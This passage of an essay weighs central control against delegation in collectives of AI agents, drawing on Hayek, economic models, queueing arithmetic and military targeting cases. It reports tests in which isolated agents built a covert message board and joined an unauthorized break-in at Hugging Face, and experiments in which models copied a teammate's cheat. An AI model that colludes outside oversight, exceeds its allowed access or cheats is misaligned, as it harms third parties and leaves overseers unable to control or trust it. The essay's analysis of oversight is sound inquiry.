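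Imas and colleagues do not predict this, and they stress how badly agents currently coordinate. They also model how large firms become, but not who makes which decisions inside them. A giant firm of AI copies could leave nearly every decision to the copy nearest the problem, so their result supports Patel on scale but not on micromanagement.

### Hayek and the person on the spot

The classic argument against centralization is Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which attacks the idea that one authority could plan a whole economy. Hayek thought the planners had overlooked a humble kind of knowledge, that of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty cargo steamers and someone who notices an idle machine.

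In his view, a central board could not use such knowledge because the knowledge would arrive as statistics. To compile statistics, clerks have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a particular decision may depend on exactly those differences. Circumstances also change daily, so a board that collected all the facts before issuing orders would be too late. The "man on the spot" therefore has to make the decisions.

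Hayek thought the man on the spot also needed to know how his decisions fit in with everyone else's, and that he could get this information in condensed form from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users all over the world use less of it without knowing why. An orchestrator in an AI collective could likewise publish a price for computing time and let each agent judge whether its next search is worth it, instead of approving searches one by one.

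Hayek's most useful point for AI is that the choice between central and local control depends on whether it is easier to bring all the relevant local knowledge to the centre or to give local people the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together. Fast links make both easier, so instant messages alone are no argument for central control. Similarly, the survey of manufacturers found that plant managers had more autonomy where a shared database was in use.

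### How far AI weakens Hayek's argument

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI undermines Hayek's case for decentralization by turning unwritten know-how into data that a headquarters can copy, and by letting the headquarters process far more data. They point to businesses that centralized even with older technology. In the 1980s, the Mrs. Fields chain of biscuit shops used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, after which central managers decided what each store would stock.

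Their model compares central and local ownership of a firm's units, such as its cafés, with two measures. The first, λ, is how many times more an investment in one unit is worth when headquarters coordinates it with the others. The second, α, is the share of an investment's value that a local manager could get without headquarters, from 0 to 1. With N units, of which headquarters can process only K, central ownership is certain to be more efficient if:

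λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

In a firm with 100 units and an α of 0.2, if headquarters can process all 100 units, coordination has to multiply the value of investments by a little over 1.2 for central control to be worthwhile. That multiple rises to 2.4 if headquarters can process only 50 units, and to 12 if it can process only ten. AI that increases K, the number of units headquarters can process, therefore makes central control worthwhile in many more firms.

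The logic is sound, but it fits human firms better than AI collectives. In the model, local ownership is good because people put more effort into what they own. Software agents don't need that incentive, so the model's main argument for local control doesn't apply to them. But the model also leaves out delay, which is often the main reason not to wait for the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss delay separately and accept that it would keep some decisions local even if AI made all of them. Signals take minutes to reach Mars, so rovers there must act by themselves, and trading programs and drones may have only milliseconds to react.

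Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local units. A restaurant chain's headquarters knows about marketing and supply, for example, while the local manager often just follows the manual. An independent restaurant with good AI could forecast demand as well as the chain does and would not need a headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could happen but still expect centralization wherever units depend heavily on one another. Their view seems right for both firms and agents, and it matches the experiments, in which the task mattered more than the speed of communication.

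Others disagree about whether AI weakens Hayek's case against central planning. Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have changed the debate, even if Hayek was right in his own day. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* defends Hayek against this kind of optimism, which it traces to the Chinese businessman Jack Ma, who predicted in 2016 that data would make the planned economy "increasingly big". According to a newspaper report quoted by the blogger DBx (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines also sided with Hayek in July 2026, arguing that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", and that a central intelligence would have as much trouble collecting it as a planning board would.

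Hayek's point about unwritten knowledge applies less to a collective made entirely of software than to people. A sergeant cannot hand over his sense that a village is too quiet, but an agent's whole context window can be copied to another agent in moments. The collective still faces the problem when it deals with the outside world, because agents cannot pass on information they never received from a sensor or customer.

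His point about quantity holds up better. *Artificial Organisations (2026)* compares an agent's limited context window to the limited attention that leads people to form organizations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the largest windows of 2025 at about a million tokens, or a couple of thousand pages. If each worker produces 10,000 tokens of notes on a job, the notes from a hundred workers fill a window of that size. An orchestrator with a thousand workers would have to rely on summaries or look up details as needed, and it would only look up a detail it already suspected was important.

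### A queue that instant messages cannot shorten

Even an orchestrator that understands everything it reads needs some time to decide. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a central agent takes six seconds over an average decision, so it can settle 600 an hour, and that messages to and from it take no time at all. Requests arrive at random, and some decisions take longer than others. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from sending a request to getting the decision is:

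time in hours = 1 / (600 − requests per hour)

| Requests per hour | How busy the centre is | Average time to get a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50% | 12 seconds |
| 540 | 90% | 1 minute |
| 570 | 95% | 2 minutes |
| 594 | 99% | 10 minutes |
| 660 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 540 requests an hour to 594 adds 10 per cent to the work but makes the wait ten times as long, because random requests come in clusters. A centre with time to spare clears each cluster before the next arrives, but one that is nearly always busy cannot, and it can't recover the time it spent idle during lulls. At 660 requests an hour, the centre falls 60 decisions further behind every hour. After an eight-hour day, 480 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about 48 minutes.

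The waits at 540 and 594 would be about half as long if every decision took exactly six seconds. But real requests would probably cluster more than random ones, because a single surprise can send a hundred agents to the centre at once. The centre would then be slowest in an emergency, as the radio channel was after Petty Officer Roberts fell from the helicopter.

Letting the agents make more decisions themselves makes the queue much shorter. If they settle half of the 660 requests without asking, the centre receives 330 an hour and answers in about 13 seconds. A busy orchestrator has the same reason to delegate as the busy manager in Garicano's model. Designers can detect the problem early by measuring how long agents wait.

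### Whether more copies of the centre would help

Patel's answer would be to run more copies of the centre. With two copies taking requests from the same queue, the average time from request to decision at 594 requests an hour falls from ten minutes to eight seconds. If the decisions are independent of each other, that solves the problem, and a firm can keep adding copies as long as it can afford them.

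But there is little reason to send independent decisions to a centre. An orchestrator is useful mainly when one decision affects another, for example when two copies are trying to change the same file. Each copy then has to know what the others have decided. Suppose reading about another copy's decision takes a tenth as long as making one, and every copy must read about them all.

| Copies of the centre | Decisions per hour |
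|---|---|
| 1 | 600 |
| 2 | about 1,090 |
| 10 | about 3,160 |
| 100 | about 5,500 |

A hundred copies make only about nine times as many decisions as one. No number of copies could make 6,000 decisions an hour, because at that rate each would spend all its time reading. The one-tenth figure is arbitrary, and faster reading would raise the limit, but there will be some limit as long as every copy has to follow everything.

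A collective could avoid this by having each copy look after one part of the work, read only about that part, and refer a decision to another copy when it affects more than one part. The result is a hierarchy with echelons, much like the one Cursor arrived at by trial and error. Patel's 30,000 copies of AI Sundar would need something similar, unless their jobs were almost entirely separate.

A hierarchy of AI copies would still be better than an army's in some ways. A copy in charge of one part would have the same skills as the copy above it and no rival ambitions. It could also send up its full notes when a summary was not enough, and a firm could add a layer of command and remove it the same day. These are reasons to expect a well-designed collective to delegate more than a human organization does, since delegating to a copy risks so little.

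### When every agent makes the same mistake

A central error can reach every agent in two ways. The orchestrator may give a bad order that the workers carry out faithfully, as Cursor's did, or the model may have a flaw that every copy shares, whoever is in charge. Delegation helps with bad orders, because a worker with some freedom may notice that an order makes no sense, but it does little about a shared flaw.

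Theo Lipsky, a US Army captain, applies this to human officers in Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint*. He argues that if commanders at every echelon consult the same AI, the army has centralized its decisions "within an imperfect model", even though each officer formally decides for himself. A lieutenant may also trust the model over what he sees himself. Nichols notes that a flaw in one AI agent may be present in all of them, whereas one soldier's bad day does not affect a thousand others. He adds that engineers who find such a flaw can correct every copy at once, which no army can do with its officers.

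Agents can also reach a shared error without a central controller. Imas and his co-authors describe security tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, found a storage area they could all use and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages based on false beliefs about how the test would be graded, and 700 of the agents took part in an unauthorized break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No orchestrator ordered this. The case is a reason not to assume that decentralization is the safe choice, at least when the agents are so alike that none of them is likely to object.

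Using several models should help more than moving decisions up or down the chain of command. In Vaid's experiments, most OpenAI models copied a teammate's cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 did not. A mixed team would be more likely to include an agent that disagreed. But it would lose some of the advantages Patel describes, because different models cannot simply absorb each other's internal representations.

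### People who supervise a collective

The people above an orchestrator still have all the motives to micromanage that it lacks. They will have to answer for what the agents do, they may not trust the agents, and some will miss doing the work themselves. AI also makes monitoring easy, because a general or a manager can ask for a summary of any agent's work at any moment.

Some military writers expect the result to be more interference. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes a warning about "the micromanagement of warfare at the expense of mission command". Others expect less interference. US Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* argues that AI can filter data so that a junior leader sees only what he needs and can act on it without a layered chain of reports. The same software could support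 either central control or local decisions, which is the choice Hayek described.

How much close oversight disrupts the work depends largely on whether the subordinates are people. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), by a scholar and reserve officer, says modern headquarters have grown into "a coordination nightmare" and proposes AI agents that would shrink the staff. Fewer staff officers might mean fewer calls like those that interrupted General Hagenbeck's headquarters in Afghanistan. But a staff of agents could also send a human captain questions much faster than officers can by phone. If the captain is an AI agent too, the questions need not interrupt it, because another agent can answer them from its records. General Simpson had no such help with his telegrams in the Crimea. Oversight of an AI collective could therefore be much closer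 than oversight of people without slowing the work, provided the records are complete and the agent that summarizes them does not leave out what matters.

Giving orders is different, because the agents keep acting while their human supervisor thinks. Suppose each of a hundred agents makes a decision every ten seconds, and the supervisor needs two minutes to read a summary and reply. By then the agents have made 1,200 more decisions, and the instruction may no longer fit the situation.

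He could insist on approving important actions before agents take them, but then the agents would have to wait for him. A person who needs two minutes to review a request properly can handle 30 an hour. By the same formula as before, requests would wait 20 minutes on average if 27 arrived each hour, and an hour if 29 did. With agents idle, he will feel strong pressure to spend less than two minutes on each request.

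The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 is the clearest sign of that pressure so far. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the Maven system, which uses AI to help find and choose targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as had been possible before. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. Giving each target the two hours that Singer's four-star general spent on one compound would have taken more than 80 people watching round the clock. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war, when they had more time, so the average is weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed a particular target.

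Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said that AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes him but warns that officers may rely too much on the system, even though they are supposed to review every target. Critics raised the same concern at a hearing in Washington in September (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The pace is likely to increase. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes software agents built to speed up targeting.

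It is hard to say how far officers defer to AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares West Point with the general public, notes that researchers have done little work on this in military settings. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked an AI for a plan, and the plan ignored limits on the available resources. The players realized this half an hour into the game, but one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay." The delay nearly lost them the game.

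In another exercise that month, students planned a response to a Chinese cyberattack without considering Taiwan, and the AI did not mention it either. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and the model was GPT-4o, far behind today's models. A better model would make fewer such mistakes, but officers might then check it even less often.

Interference and neglect could easily happen together. A senior person with good summaries and little time will probably pick out a few striking matters, intervene in those, and let the rest through unread. President Johnson did much the same when he focused on bombing targets in North Vietnam and gave too little attention to the ground war. In an AI collective, far more would go unread.

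Supervisors can avoid this by deciding less and setting more limits in advance. Nichols gives a small example. Since 2023, dozens of AI agents running in his basement have looked for underpriced AI hardware, even when he is unreachable. He calls his approach mission command. He gives the agents a purpose and controls them mainly through limits on their tools, other guardrails and an off switch. This seems to suit the job, but a bad decision costs him only money, and he admits that nobody audits him except himself.

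It is doubtful that mission command is the right name. *Meaningful Human Command (2026)* notes that the doctrine delegates responsibility through trust in leaders at every level, and questions whether all its principles can apply to machines. Nichols's point about blame suggests that not all of them can, because he can delegate decisions to his agents but not the responsibility for them. An officer in that position has good reason to supervise the agents closely.

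Nichols also thinks that relying on models that run on a vendor's servers pulls the Pentagon towards centralization, and that an enemy could cut the connection and leave units with no agents. He would rather give units smaller models that they control. General Milley had a similar worry about jammed radios. The argument is strong wherever an enemy can reach the link, but it matters much less to a company whose agents all run in one data centre.

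He proposes that the military spend a year testing about half a dozen units, each with ten people and the rest of its staff made up of agents. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and avoid lethal force. Each would have to record every order, every task one agent gave another, and every human intervention. Researchers could then count how often people intervened and check whether the results improved, which nobody did for the commanders who watched from helicopters in Vietnam or on video screens in Iraq.
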